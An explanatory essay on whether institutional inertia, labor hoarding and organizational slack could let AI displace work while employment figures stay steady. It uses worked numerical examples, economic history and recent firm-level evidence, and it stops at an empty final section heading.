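# Could Institutional Inertia Hide AI Labor Displacement Behind Steady Employment?

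## What would it mean for steady employment to hide displacement?

In the economics of technology, displacement is the transfer of work from people to machines. It often puts people out of work, but a machine can also take over half of an office's work while everyone stays on the payroll. Hidden displacement leaves the affected people employed, so it does not appear in the statistics that most public discussion of artificial intelligence (AI) and work relies on, such as layoffs, unemployment and the number of people in an occupation. If employers kept people on after AI had taken over much of their work, whether out of caution, habit or legal obligation, employment would hold steady while each employee's contribution fell.

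This runs against the standard account of why firms employ people in the first place.

### Why a firm employs the number of people it does

The central quantity is the marginal product of labor, the extra output a firm gets from employing one more person, or loses by employing one fewer. OpenStax's *The Theory of Labor Markets*, an introductory textbook chapter, uses a firm whose first worker adds four units of output, the second three, the third two and the fourth one. Each adds less than the one before because the workers share a fixed stock of equipment. If each unit sells for $4, the four workers add $16, $12, $8 and $4 in revenue. At a wage of $8, the firm hires three people, because the third brings in just enough to cover the wage and a fourth would bring in only $4. In general, a firm that wants the highest profit hires until the wage equals the value of the marginal product.

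If every firm followed this rule at every moment, hidden displacement could not exist. Once AI pushed the value of someone's marginal product below the wage, the firm would cut the job or the pay. But the rule ignores the cost of dismissing and rehiring people, which gives firms a reason to hoard labor, or deliberately keep more workers than current output needs. It also assumes that competition forces employers to pay workers the full value of their marginal product. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that explanations of past wage inequality depend heavily on how much power over pay employers are thought to have. That power matters here too, because an employer who pays $6,000 a month to someone who brings in $8,000 doesn't lose money on the job until that person's contribution falls by more than a quarter.

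### Ten people and a hundred reports

A hypothetical firm employs ten people who each write ten reports a month, and its clients want exactly 100. Each writer's marginal product is ten reports, because if one leaves, clients get 90. The firm then buys an AI system that lets each person write 20.

Suppose clients still want 100 reports. Five people can now write them all, so the other five are surplus workers, meaning that output would not change if they left. The tenth writer's marginal product has fallen from ten reports to zero, because the other nine could write 180. A textbook firm would dismiss five people. If this firm keeps them, it still has ten employees, delivers 100 reports, and has an output per worker (total output divided by headcount) of ten.

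Now suppose that demand doubles. Ten people write 200 reports, nobody is surplus, and losing one writer reduces the firm's output by 20 reports instead of ten. Or suppose that the AI saves no time, perhaps because correcting its drafts takes as long as writing from scratch. Then ten people write 100 reports, as they did before.

| Situation | Staff | Reports a month | Output per worker | Reports lost if one person leaves | Surplus workers |
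|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Faster writing, demand flat, everyone stays | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Faster writing, demand doubles | 10 | 200 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| AI saves no time | 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Faster writing, demand flat, firm dismisses five | 5 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Faster writing, demand rises to 120 | 10 | 120 | 12 | 0 | 4 |

You cannot tell from headcount alone whether a firm has hidden displacement, doubled demand, or a useless AI system. Output figures identify the firm whose demand doubled, but they don't separate the firm with five surplus writers from the firm with the useless tool, because both have ten people and produce 100 reports. Those two firms differ only in what would happen if somebody left, which their accounts don't record.

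Whether demand grows depends largely on price. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Alex Imas and a co-author work through a similar case with ten workers who each make one calculator a day and then become able to make ten. If buyers want roughly the same number of calculators at the lower price, the firm fires nine people. If they want far more, it hires. The dividing line is an elasticity of demand of one, the point at which a price cut brings a proportional rise in sales. In the report-writing firm, suppose a report sells for $600 and a writer costs $6,000 a month, so that ten reports pay the wage. If the price has to fall to $300 before clients will buy 200 reports, 20 reports pay the same wage and all ten jobs survive (leaving aside the cost of the AI). If clients would buy 200 at $400, each writer brings in $8,000 and the firm has reason to hire more.

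The last row of the table is the easiest to misread. Demand has risen by a fifth and output per worker has risen with it, so a manager could fairly report that AI had made the staff more productive. Yet four people are surplus, and the marginal product of the tenth writer is zero. Output per worker is an average that includes whatever the machines add, but employers decide whether to hire by looking at what one more person would add. Automation can raise the average while leaving that addition flat or reducing it, so a rise in output per worker does not rule out hidden displacement. *Rebalancing AI* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2023) centers its case against assuming that productivity growth creates jobs on this distinction between average and marginal product.

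### Headcount, hours, pay and hiring

When marginal product falls, a firm can cut hours instead of dismissing workers. If all ten writers go to half time, headcount stays at ten and output per worker at ten reports, but measured output per hour doubles, as long as someone records the shorter hours. If the writers stay at their desks all day with half as much to do, output per hour does not change either.

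Pay can also fall instead of headcount, since ten people at half pay cost the same as five at full pay. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a theory from Torsten Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, that AI is compressing wages while leaving job counts intact. This is an investor's conjecture, but the mechanism is sound and can operate even where employment grows. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes a hypothetical tool that guides untrained people through aircraft maintenance. Airlines might hire more technicians because each one gets more done, but the technicians' pay would still fall because the tool would make their expertise less scarce.

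Hiring less is the least visible way for a firm to adjust. If two of the ten writers leave each year and the firm does not replace them, attrition reduces the staff to five in less than three years without any dismissals. The applicants who would have filled those posts lose out. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) models a labor market in which AI systems compete with people for vacancies. When an AI worker costs nearly as much as a human one, firms in the model stop dismissing people, and all displacement happens through hiring. Cheaper AI displaces fewer people in the model because it leads firms to expand. These results come from a model, not from measurements, but they are a reason to count hires as well as layoffs.

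Changes in hours, pay and hiring all show up in statistics, though in different ones. Displacement is fully hidden only where a firm keeps the same people on the same hours and pay and replaces those who leave.

### Three readings of a flat headcount

When employment in some occupation stays level after AI arrives, there are three explanations to choose from.

**Hidden displacement.** The machines do much of the work, nothing of equal value has filled the freed time, and employers are carrying surplus workers.

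**Workers made more valuable.** Work has passed to machines here too, but the people now do more of something else that customers or colleagues want. A model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, which Imas and the co-author explain, shows how this can happen inside a single job. Suppose that a report involves four tasks, and that its value is the four quality scores multiplied together, so that one botched task ruins the whole. A writer with four hours spends one on each task and scores 1 each time, for a total of 1. AI then takes over two of the tasks and does them worse, at 0.6. The writer now has two hours for each remaining task and scores 2 on both. The total is 0.6 × 0.6 × 2 × 2, or 1.44. Mediocre automation has raised the value of the report by 44 percent, because the writer could concentrate. In general, with *n* tasks, of which AI does *k* at quality *θ*, and a worker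 who has *h* hours and produces quality *a* per hour, output rises when

*θ*^*k* × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*) > (*ah*/*n*)^*n*.

The gain depends on the person still having tasks to do. When AI does all four, the person has no task to spend the freed hours on.

Radiology is the usual real-world example. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said ten years ago that people should stop training radiologists. AI tools have since become well established in medical imaging, and demand for radiologists has risen. This refutes the forecast behind his advice, but it is weaker evidence that AI made radiologists more valuable, because an aging population needs more scans anyway.

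**No real effect.** Firms have bought the tools, or say they have, but little work has shifted to them. Reorganizing an office around a new technology takes time, and some tools are not worth the effort.

The same flat employment figure can fit several of these readings. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compared job flows at American workplaces up to the first quarter of 2026 and found no difference by AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or is observed to be used for. The paper's model predicts that result, because an efficiency gain that spreads over seven years barely reduces total hours, while the same gain arriving at once cuts them by 4.6 percent. But the paper concedes that the result would be the same if AI had no effect on payrolls. Evidence that workers have changed what they do is also ambiguous. *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, a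 post on the economics blog Noahpinion, cites research by Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) in which Danish workers mostly moved to new tasks without losing their jobs. Those workers have kept or raised their value if employers would miss the new tasks, but if the tasks are filler, steady employment is hiding their displacement.

### A real office: the Council of Economic Advisers

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, has made such estimates for a real workplace. From mid-2013 to the beginning of 2017, he chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which has a staff of about 35, advises the president and publishes reports. *AI economic research is getting really good* (Irwin, 2026) quoted Furman in October 2026 as saying he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose current AI systems over 20 of the council's staff. On November 1, in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman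 (2026) went further, writing that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did under him.

Furman would keep people whose work consists of meetings, briefings, testimony and persuasion. He was also a junior staffer at the council in the 1990s, and estimates that AI under senior direction could do 95 percent of that job. On this account, whether people are replaceable depends on their mix of tasks, not their rank or talent. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, which manages the policy process, spend their days running meetings and building coalitions, so they are probably safer than some senior economists at the Council of Economic Advisers.

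Furman's figures imply some 25 surplus workers out of 35 if the council's job were to reproduce its reports from 2013 to 2017. Furman himself distinguishes reproducing past work from deciding what to do next, which he considers the more important question. The same question about demand arises in the report-writing firm. With AI, the 25 economists might take on problems the council never had time for, and then they would not be surplus. Casey Mulligan, who served on the council in Donald Trump's first term, says this happened at two federal offices where he built AI tools, and that the offices needed more economists because faster research raised demand for it (Irwin, 2026, *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*).

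Other replies dispute the estimate of how much AI can take over. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, points out that officials want to know how a statistic bears on the president's agenda and even on that day's trip, which takes someone who can sense what those officials care about. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, lists the senior posts that Furman's staff went on to hold. If junior jobs also produce future senior economists, counting this month's memos understates the marginal product. These are the opinions of people who know the work well, and nobody has tried running the council with ten people. But the council shows how hard it is to see surplus staff in an office that sells nothing. Its memos have no market price, so no one can compare the value of the last economist's work with the salary.

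### Who could be keeping surplus workers on

Someone has to choose, or be obliged, to keep paying the five surplus writers, most obviously the firm's managers. They may be hoarding labor because they expect to need it again, or they may not have noticed how much time is free. Organizations often carry slack, meaning more resources than their output requires, and staff time is easy to lose track of.

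Lawmakers can take the choice away from managers with a staffing rule, which requires a human, or a certain number of humans, to perform a task. A law requiring a qualified person to write every report by hand would keep all ten writers busy however good the software became. Unions can win similar protection in a contract, which lasts until the two sides renegotiate.

Lenders can keep surplus staff employed when the wage bill would otherwise bankrupt the firm. A zombie firm is one that for years cannot cover its interest payments from its earnings and survives on cheap credit or support. A bank that keeps renewing such a firm's loans is unintentionally paying for its surplus staff. Governments can do the same with subsidies, or they can pay for idle time openly through short-time work, in which the state replaces part of the wages of employees whose employers cut their hours instead of their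 jobs. Governments are also large employers, and they have no profits to fall when an office has more people than it needs.

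## Why would a firm keep workers it no longer needs?

Dismissing and rehiring people costs money, so a firm that expects to need its staff again may lose less by paying them through a quiet spell than by letting them go. Economists call this labor hoarding, and they developed the idea to explain why firms keep workers in recessions, when the missing work usually comes back. The number of jobs hoarding could protect depends largely on whether the work returns, and AI may take it away for good.

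### A puzzle about recessions

For the first half of the twentieth century, most economists believed that workers produced more per hour during downturns. As Biddle recounts in *The Genealogy of the Labor Hoarding Concept* (2014), Wesley Mitchell argued in 1913 that employers dismiss their least efficient workers first, and that the rest work harder for fear of losing their jobs. Textbook theory also predicted this, since a smaller staff has more equipment per person.

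Statistics showed instead that workers usually produced less per hour when business was slow. In 1960 Thor Hultgren, of the National Bureau of Economic Research in the United States, published a study of 90 expansions and 99 contractions of output in individual industries. Hours worked per unit of output fell in 83 of the expansions and rose in 70 of the contractions.

Arthur Okun estimated in 1962 that when American output fell 1 percent below its trend, total hours of work fell by only about two thirds of a percent, and output per hour fell by the remaining third. *The Demise of Okun's Law and of Procyclical Fluctuations* (Gordon 2010) attributes half of the decline in hours to a lower employment rate, and the rest to shorter working weeks and people leaving the labor force. So a 3 percent drop in output lowered the employment rate by only about 1 percent.

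Okun suspected that employers could not adjust their staff quickly, or did not want to. He listed contractual commitments, the expense of laying people off and hiring again, the effect on morale, and the skills employees had picked up on the job, which could make it worthwhile "to stockpile underemployed labor". Two years later, Robert Solow called this "labor hoarding" in his presidential address to the Econometric Society. During the Second World War, critics had used the phrase to accuse manufacturers of taking on more workers than they needed in case of future orders.

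### Labor as an investment

Walter Oi worked out the theory in an article also published in 1962. A firm's wage bill rises and falls with the amount of work it buys, but it pays for recruiting and training only once, when someone joins. Oi therefore called labor a "quasi-fixed" factor of production, meaning that its cost is partly variable and partly fixed. The blog post *Walter Oi and the Productivity Puzzle* (Uneasy Money, 2016) quotes Oi describing these one-time costs as "an investment by the firms in its labor force".

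A firm must recover what it spends on hiring and training, so a new employee must bring in more than the wage. In *Fixed Employment Costs of Specialized Labor*, a later restatement, Oi writes this condition as MVP = W + q, where MVP is the value of the marginal product, W is the wage, and q is the cost of hiring and training, spread over the time the employee will probably stay.

Suppose that recruiting and training someone costs $10,000, that the firm wants a return of 0.5 percent a month on its money, and that each employee has a 1.5 percent chance of leaving in any month. The firm then has to recover about 2 percent of the $10,000 every month, or $200. If the wage is $5,000 a month, it will hire only people who bring in at least $5,200. But it cannot get the $10,000 back once it is spent, so it has no reason to dismiss anyone who brings in more than $5,000. AI could therefore reduce the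 marginal product of a worker who brings in $5,200 by almost 4 percent without putting the job at risk.

The more a firm has spent on training people, the longer it should hold on to them. To test this, Oi first used figures from the manufacturer International Harvester to show that better-paid workers cost more to hire and train. He then compared employment in four industries in 1928 and 1931, before and after the crash, and found that high-wage occupations generally lost a smaller share of their jobs than low-wage ones.

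Employers keep trained workers through a slump because they expect to use their training again. If AI takes over the tasks those workers trained for, the investment in their training loses its value, and the firm no longer has that reason to keep them. Labor hoarding may therefore not be strongest among the well-paid professionals whose work AI now reaches.

Output per hour may also fall in a recession because a factory needs some workers however little it produces. A plant running at half capacity may still need a guard, a foreman and a boiler operator. Low output per hour in a slump is therefore weak evidence of labor hoarding. A better test is to find out how many workers a plant could have managed without.

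### How much surplus labor did firms carry?

In a survey published in 1985, Jon Fay and James Medoff asked plant managers how far paid blue-collar hours had fallen below normal at the lowest point of their plant's most recent downturn. They also asked how far hours would have fallen if the plant had cut back to the minimum technically necessary for its actual output. The difference between the two answers is the plant's surplus labor.

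*Excess Labor and the Business Cycle* (Fair 1984) describes a survey of managers at 168 American manufacturing plants, conducted in 1981 and 1982, during or soon after two recessions. At the trough, the typical plant paid for 8 percent more blue-collar hours than it needed for its output. About half of the extra hours went into other useful work, such as maintenance, which left 4 percent as hoarded labor.

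This evidence is unusually direct, but it relies on managers' estimates of how few people they could have run their plants with, something most had never tried. It also leaves out office staff, whose idle time is harder to see and whose tasks today's AI is more likely to take over.

Fair checked the result against national statistics. He assumed that nobody was idle in the quarters when output per paid hour peaked, drew straight lines between the peaks, and counted any shortfall below the line as excess labor. By this measure, American firms paid for 4.5 percent more hours than they needed in late 1980 and 5.5 percent more in early 1982. The highest figure since the early 1950s was 8.4 percent, in the last quarter of 1960. These figures are close to the survey's, but Fair's last peak was in 1977 and he extended the line from there, so a real slowdown in productivity growth after that date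 would look like hoarding.

Fair also estimated that, other things being equal, firms eliminated about 14 percent of their surplus workers each quarter. At that rate, a little over half would still be there after one year and about a sixth after three. Firms cut working hours faster than jobs, closing 28 percent of the gap between actual and desired hours each quarter. When Fair simulated a slump that left output 8 percent lower from the second quarter on, excess hours rose by about four percentage points and had fallen back by half two quarters later.

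American firms seem to have become quicker to cut labor since Okun's time. He had seen output per hour fall in recessions, but Gordon found that this pattern almost disappeared from US data after the mid-1980s, because employers began to cut hours nearly in step with output. Gordon attributes this to weaker unions, a lower real minimum wage and executive pay tied to share prices, and calls his explanation the "disposable worker hypothesis". In the same years, recessions began to be followed by jobless recoveries, in which output recovers but employment does not. In 2007–09, output fell at least as far in Europe as in the United States, but unemployment rose much less in Europe, where some governments were paying for short-time work.

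Gordon later revised part of this account in *A New Interpretation of U.S. Productivity Growth Dynamics, 1950-2023* (Gordon and Sayed, 2024), which found that output per hour began to rise and fall with output again after 2010. Gordon and Sayed attribute the gap in this pattern to steadier growth between 1986 and 2006, when firms could more easily tell whether a change in demand would last. But in the recessions of 2008–09 and 2020, they found that firms made "excess layoffs" instead of hoarding labor. Firms cut hours by much more than the fall in output would normally have led them to, then took years to rehire. As a result, output per hour grew by 6.6 percent in 2009.

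### When keeping someone costs less than letting them go

A firm should keep a worker as long as it expects to lose less by doing so than the cost of dismissal.

Take the employee who earns $5,000 a month, and suppose that AI has reduced that person's marginal product to $3,000. The firm now loses $2,000 every month. Dismissal would cost $20,000 in notice, severance pay and legal work. The chance of leaving in any month is still 1.5 percent, which matters because a person who resigns stops costing the firm anything. Money is still worth 0.5 percent a month, so a loss next year weighs a little less than a loss today. If *s* is the monthly loss, *a* the chance of leaving and *r* the discount rate, then keeping the worker for *T* months costs

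*s*/(*a* + *r*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*a* + *r*)*T*)).

With these numbers, waiting *T* months costs $100,000 × (1 − *e*^(−0.02*T*)), which reaches $20,000 after about 11 months. If the manager expects the work to come back sooner than that, keeping the worker is cheaper. If the work is never coming back, waiting costs $100,000, and the firm should dismiss the worker at once. A permanent loss is worth accepting only if it is below $400 a month, or 8 percent of the wage.

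| Worker's marginal product (wage $5,000) | Monthly loss | Cost of keeping the worker if the loss is permanent | Longest temporary loss worth riding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,600 | $400 | $20,000 | No limit |
| $4,000 | $1,000 | $50,000 | About 26 months |
| $3,000 | $2,000 | $100,000 | About 11 months |
| $0 | $5,000 | $250,000 | About 4 months |

The bottom row represents the five surplus writers in the report-writing firm. A firm would keep such a person indefinitely only if dismissal cost more than $250,000, which is over four years' pay. Few employers face a cost that high unless a contract or a law imposes it.

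If the work is coming back, a firm that dismisses someone today will have to recruit and train a successor later. Adding $10,000 for that extends the longest wait in the third row from 11 months to about 16. If AI has permanently taken over the work, the firm won't need a successor, so this cost doesn't apply. Neither does Okun's strongest reason for keeping surplus workers, which is that the firm will want their skills again.

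When a recession ends, new orders give idle workers something to do. Biddle quotes a 1936 column in which Walter Lippmann explained that hiring had lagged behind the recovery from the Great Depression because employers had kept more men than they needed and used the first new orders to keep them busy. Lasting automation brings no such orders unless demand grows. Labor hoarding therefore suits temporary slumps, and by itself it would protect few jobs from a machine that can permanently do the work.

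The rule assumes that a manager knows each worker's marginal product and wants to minimize costs, but often neither is true. It also assumes that the manager knows whether the change is permanent.

### What if the firm is not sure the change will last?

A manager who has watched an AI system handle most of a department's work for a month does not know how it will perform on unusual cases or how customers will react. Dismissing workers is expensive to undo, so waiting to find out has some value. Economists call this option value, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to act later.

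Suppose that the worker above is losing the firm $2,000 a month, and that the manager thinks there is an even chance that the AI system will turn out to do the job properly. In six months the answer will be clear. If the system fails, the worker's marginal product will return to the level of the wage. Leaving aside interest and resignations, the choices look like this:

- **Dismiss now.** This costs $20,000, plus an even chance of having to spend $10,000 on a replacement, for an expected total of $25,000.
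- **Wait six months, then decide.** This costs $12,000 in losses, plus an even chance of paying the $20,000 for dismissal after all, for an expected total of $22,000.

Waiting is cheaper by $3,000. If the manager had to choose today between dismissing the worker and keeping them permanently, dismissal would clearly be better, because keeping them carries an even chance of a $100,000 loss, or an expected loss of $50,000. Keeping the worker for now makes sense because the manager can change the decision later.

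But dismissal would be cheaper if the manager put the chance of success above 60 percent, or if finding out took longer than seven and a half months. Uncertainty can justify a trial period, but spending years finding out costs a firm more than the information is worth.

In *The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks*, Bloom (2009) built this reasoning into a model of many firms and estimated it with company data. Because hiring and firing both cost money, each firm has a range of business conditions in which it does neither. In the running example, the firm hires a person who would bring in more than about $5,200, dismisses one who brings in less than about $4,600, and makes no change in between. Bloom found that this range widens when the future becomes harder to predict, so firms react less to both good and bad news.

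But when Bloom's firms freeze, their staff shrinks, because they stop hiring while people continue to leave. In his simulation of a large uncertainty shock, hiring falls dramatically for four months and bounces back once the uncertainty passes. The actual shocks he studied, such as the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001, had similarly brief effects. On average, American industrial production fell by about 1 percent within four months and was rebounding from the seventh. Uncertainty about AI could last longer, because each new generation of models reopens the question of what AI can do. It would then hold back both dismissals and hiring for longer.

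High dismissal costs may make firms more likely to keep workers they no longer need. In *Firing Costs and Labour Demand* (1990), Bentolila and Bertola model firms facing such costs and find that the costs discourage firing more than they discourage hiring, which raises average employment slightly. They argue that high firing costs, together with slower and more uncertain growth and fewer resignations, help explain how employment behaved in the largest European countries after the first oil shock in the 1970s. But dismissal law alone may have only a small effect. Ball, Leigh and Loungani compared how strongly unemployment responds to output in different countries and found that the differences are not related to how strictly each country protects employees from dismissal.

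### Firms that did not wait

Several companies dismissed workers because of AI and then found they still needed them. Abdel-Fattah (2026), in *Fired by AI, Rehired by Reality*, collects the best-known examples. Ford rehired 350 veteran engineers after its AI quality-control systems failed to prevent a costly decline in vehicle quality. The systems compared parts with written specifications, but the engineers had been catching faults that no specification mentioned. Many of the most experienced engineers had left before anyone recorded what they knew.

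Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs, then reversed the decision because its voice bot could not handle the complexity of the calls. Call volumes rose, staff worked overtime, and managers had to answer phones. Klarna, a payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, but by mid-2025 the company was again recruiting people for customer service. IBM automated about 94 percent of routine requests to its human resources department and later announced plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, though this was more a change of strategy than a reversal.

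By the rule, these employers misjudged the marginal product of the people they dismissed. They counted how many cases the machine could handle, but most of the staff's value lay in the few cases it could not. A manager who has read about Ford has a reason to wait before making similar cuts.

There are two reasons not to make too much of these reversals. First, reversals attract attention, and Abdel-Fattah was looking for them. She found no documented reversal at Salesforce, which eliminated 4,000 customer support jobs, or at Amazon, which cut about 16,000 corporate jobs in the first quarter of 2026 during a wider wave of technology layoffs. Ford and Commonwealth Bank together restored fewer than 400 jobs. Second, the companies that rehired had dismissed people too early, much as Gordon and Sayed believe American firms did in 2009 and 2020, so they are not examples of labor hoarding. Abdel-Fattah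 argues that investors encouraged early dismissals by rewarding visible cuts in headcount, while the cost of lower quality appeared several quarters later.

The cases also become outdated quickly, because most of these companies were using systems from 2023 to 2025 and models have improved a great deal since then. An employer who was right to wait in 2024 may find in 2026 that the question has been settled, so uncertainty is no longer a reason to keep the staff.

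### Waiting for people to leave

How long attrition takes to remove surplus workers depends on how quickly people leave and on how fast the need for them falls.

A firm of 1,000 people with attrition of 12 percent a year, spread evenly through the year, would have 1,000 × *e*^(−0.12*t*) people left after *t* years without hiring. If AI caused a one-time drop of 20 percent in the number of people the firm needs, to 800, attrition would remove the surplus in 1.9 years. Until then, headcount would overstate how many people the firm needs, by 200 at first and by less each month.

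This is much cheaper than the earlier calculation would suggest. There, the firm was waiting for one particular person to resign, which takes more than five years on average at 1.5 percent a month. Here, when anyone leaves, the firm can move a surplus employee into the vacancy, so it carries each of the 200 surplus posts for about 11 months on average. If each post loses the firm $2,000 a month, that comes to about $21,500 a post, close to the $20,000 cost of a dismissal. A firm that also cares about morale or bad publicity could reasonably prefer attrition.

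Moving surplus workers into vacated jobs only works if they can do those jobs. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors in February 2026 that AI had displaced workers there and that the bank was redeploying them. A bank of that size always has openings, unlike a small firm of report writers. If surplus employees could fill only half the vacancies and the firm had to hire outsiders for the rest, absorbing the same surplus would take 3.7 years.

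Attrition works far less well when the number of workers a firm needs keeps falling. The next table shows the same firm if AI cuts that number by 20 percent every year.

| Years | Staff remaining | Staff needed | Surplus workers | Surplus as a share of remaining staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 887 | 800 | 87 | 10% |
| 2 | 787 | 640 | 147 | 19% |
| 3 | 698 | 512 | 186 | 27% |
| 5 | 549 | 328 | 221 | 40% |

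After three years, 302 people have left and the firm has dismissed nobody, yet 27 percent of the remaining staff are surplus. The plants Fay and Medoff studied had 8 percent more labor than they needed at the bottom of a recession, and that figure includes workers who were doing other useful jobs. Such a firm would be under heavy pressure to start dismissals well before the third year. Attrition of 12 percent a year can prevent a surplus only if the need for staff falls by no more than about 11 percent a year.

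These calculations also assume constant attrition, but fewer people will risk resigning if other employers have stopped hiring because they too are unsure about AI. With attrition of 8 percent instead of 12, the one-time surplus would take 2.8 years to clear. If the need for staff instead kept falling by a fifth every year, 8 percent attrition would leave 35 percent of the remaining employees surplus after three years.

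## How much surplus can an organization carry without noticing?

A manager who hoards labor knows that some of the staff are surplus, but many managers never work this out. Suppose AI lets each of ten people in an office finish a 40-hour week's work in 30 hours. The office now pays for 400 hours and needs 300, so eight people could do everything. Two are surplus, but no one could say which two, because all ten have work to do. They fill the spare hours with longer meetings and slower replies, and still finish the weekly report on time.

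This is organizational slack. Unlike labor hoarding, it needs no decision by anyone.

### Why slack builds up

*A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by Richard Cyert and James March, is the classic account of organizational slack. It describes a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, each of whom wants something in return for staying. Slack is whatever the firm has beyond the "payments required to maintain the coalition" (quoted by the management scholar Osamu Suzuki). Shareholders may get some of it as generous dividends and customers as low prices. Some goes to departments that grow without anyone checking whether their work justifies the expense.

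Cyert and March argued that slack, a firm's surplus resources, grows in good times because people's demands rise more slowly than the firm's income. In bad times the firm can cut this slack before it comes into conflict with anyone. An AI system that halves the time a report takes has an effect like that of an unusually good year, because the firm's resources grow before anyone has thought to claim them. On this account, surplus staff time would build up unnoticed and last until the firm came under pressure.

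Slack is also useful to the people who have it. In *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management*, the sociologist Erhard Friedberg describes it as hidden reserves that let people escape the constraints management puts on them. Someone with a spare hour can use it to deal with an emergency or help a colleague, and has little reason to tell management about it.

In 1966 the economist Harvey Leibenstein used the term X-efficiency for how well a firm uses the people and equipment it already has. X-inefficiency is the gap between what they produce and what they could produce. One of his examples was a pair of oil refineries in Egypt, less than half a mile apart. For years one produced nearly twice as much per worker as the other, until new managers began to improve the weaker refinery with the same workforce. Leibenstein attributed X-inefficiency partly to employment contracts, which fix pay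 and hours but not effort, and partly to the fact that nobody knows exactly how much a given staff could produce. AI makes the second problem worse, because a manager who knows how long a report takes by hand may not know how long it should take with software that changes every few months.

*The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing 'Tough' Environments* (Bradley et al., 2010) describes two schools of thought, one that sees slack as a source of inefficiency and another that sees it as a buffer against shocks and a source of experiments. The evidence is mixed. Researchers have partly reconciled it by fitting a curve instead of a straight line, which would make sense if a little slack helps a firm and a lot hurts it. So some employees who look surplus this month may be worth their pay over several years.

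### Do managers prefer a quiet life?

Economists have long suspected that managers build empires because a larger staff brings status and often higher pay. Managers may instead want to avoid effort and conflict. Either motive could keep surplus workers in their jobs, and American takeover law gave economists a way to tell the two motives apart.

The threat of a hostile takeover gives managers a reason to watch costs, because a buyer who acquires a company against its managers' wishes usually replaces them. During the 1980s, many states passed business combination laws, which made hostile takeovers of firms incorporated in the state harder to complete (*Playing It Safe*, 2014). The states acted in different years, and the laws applied based on where a company was incorporated, not where its plants were. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) could therefore compare plants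 whose owners had just gained protection with plants in the same local economy whose owners had not.

Managers protected from takeovers paid their workers more, especially white-collar workers. They closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell. Managers who wanted to expand their companies would have opened more plants, so Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers may prefer to leave things as they are. Such managers might put off dismissing workers whom AI had made surplus, but they would not hire extra people.

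This evidence is indirect, because higher wages and fewer closures don't necessarily mean surplus staff. The law professors Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan have also questioned whether the laws protected managers much, since boards could already block unwanted bids with "poison pills", which make a company's shares prohibitively expensive for a hostile buyer.

### What competition does to slack

*Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* used the same laws, which protected firms from takeovers, to test whether competition limits slack. After the laws passed, operating performance fell significantly at firms in industries with little competition, and their wages and overheads rose. Firms in competitive industries showed no significant change.

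The report-writing firm shows why. At $600 a report, it earns $60,000 a month, which just covers the wages of its ten writers, even after AI has made five of them surplus. Suppose a rival opens with five writers and the same software. It can sell 100 reports a month at $300 each and still pay everyone. If the old firm matches that price and keeps all ten writers, it loses $30,000 a month.

But competition puts no pressure on firms until one of them cuts staff and lowers its price. If every firm keeps its ten writers, the price stays at $600 and they can all afford to keep them. Slack should last longest where leaner rivals cannot enter, as in licensed industries, local monopolies and government offices.

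### What Anthropic's customers described

Evidence from inside firms that use AI is recent and mostly comes from a company that sells it. For *Working with AI* (2026), published on November 23, economists at Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, conducted 66 interviews at 58 American companies. All were Anthropic customers, ranging from startups built around AI to century-old businesses, and they included manufacturers, law firms, hedge funds and trucking companies. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the researchers chose the companies for variety and do not present them as representative. Firms that found AI useless are probably missing, since they would have little reason to keep paying for Claude.

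The Chinese business site Huxiu reports the results in *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026). Among the uses of AI whose results interviewees described, 55 percent raised the company's output through faster work, better quality or new products. Another 19 percent cut costs. Only 7 percent directly benefited employees, nearly all by making work less tedious. Just 1 percent gave employees more rest.

If these figures are right, workers spend very little of the time AI saves them idle. But 1 percent is probably too low, because people who keep the saved time for themselves are unlikely to tell a researcher working for their employer's supplier, even in an anonymous interview.

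*AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two thirds of the companies it covered had hired less because of AI, while only two had eliminated posts and dismissed the people in them. Five others had dismissed employees who refused to use AI. Most of the reduced hiring was at companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned. Ten companies hired more, mainly to introduce AI tools. Contractors did worse than employees. Nine companies cut outsourced work such as software development and customer service, and one financial firm dropped more than 100 offshore contractors.

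Most of this is displacement that would show up in hiring figures but not in employment figures for the company's own staff. A company that handles more business with the same people may have no surplus workers. One that leaves posts empty is using attrition to get rid of its surplus.

One company came closer to hidden displacement. It had introduced an AI tool that checked documents against its approval rules, and hoped to double its reviewers' output and cut the next year's hiring of reviewers by more than 90 percent. Huxiu reports that some reviewers could now finish a document in two minutes, while others still took more than ten. Managers struggled to persuade people to take on twice the work, and considered offering gift cards. Someone who takes ten minutes a document finishes 48 in an eight-hour day. A colleague who needs two minutes, but sees no reason to do more than everyone else,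 could finish 48 in about an hour and a half. This is an example of Leibenstein's X-inefficiency, because reviewers could do more with the software than they had agreed to do.

### Keeping the saved time quiet

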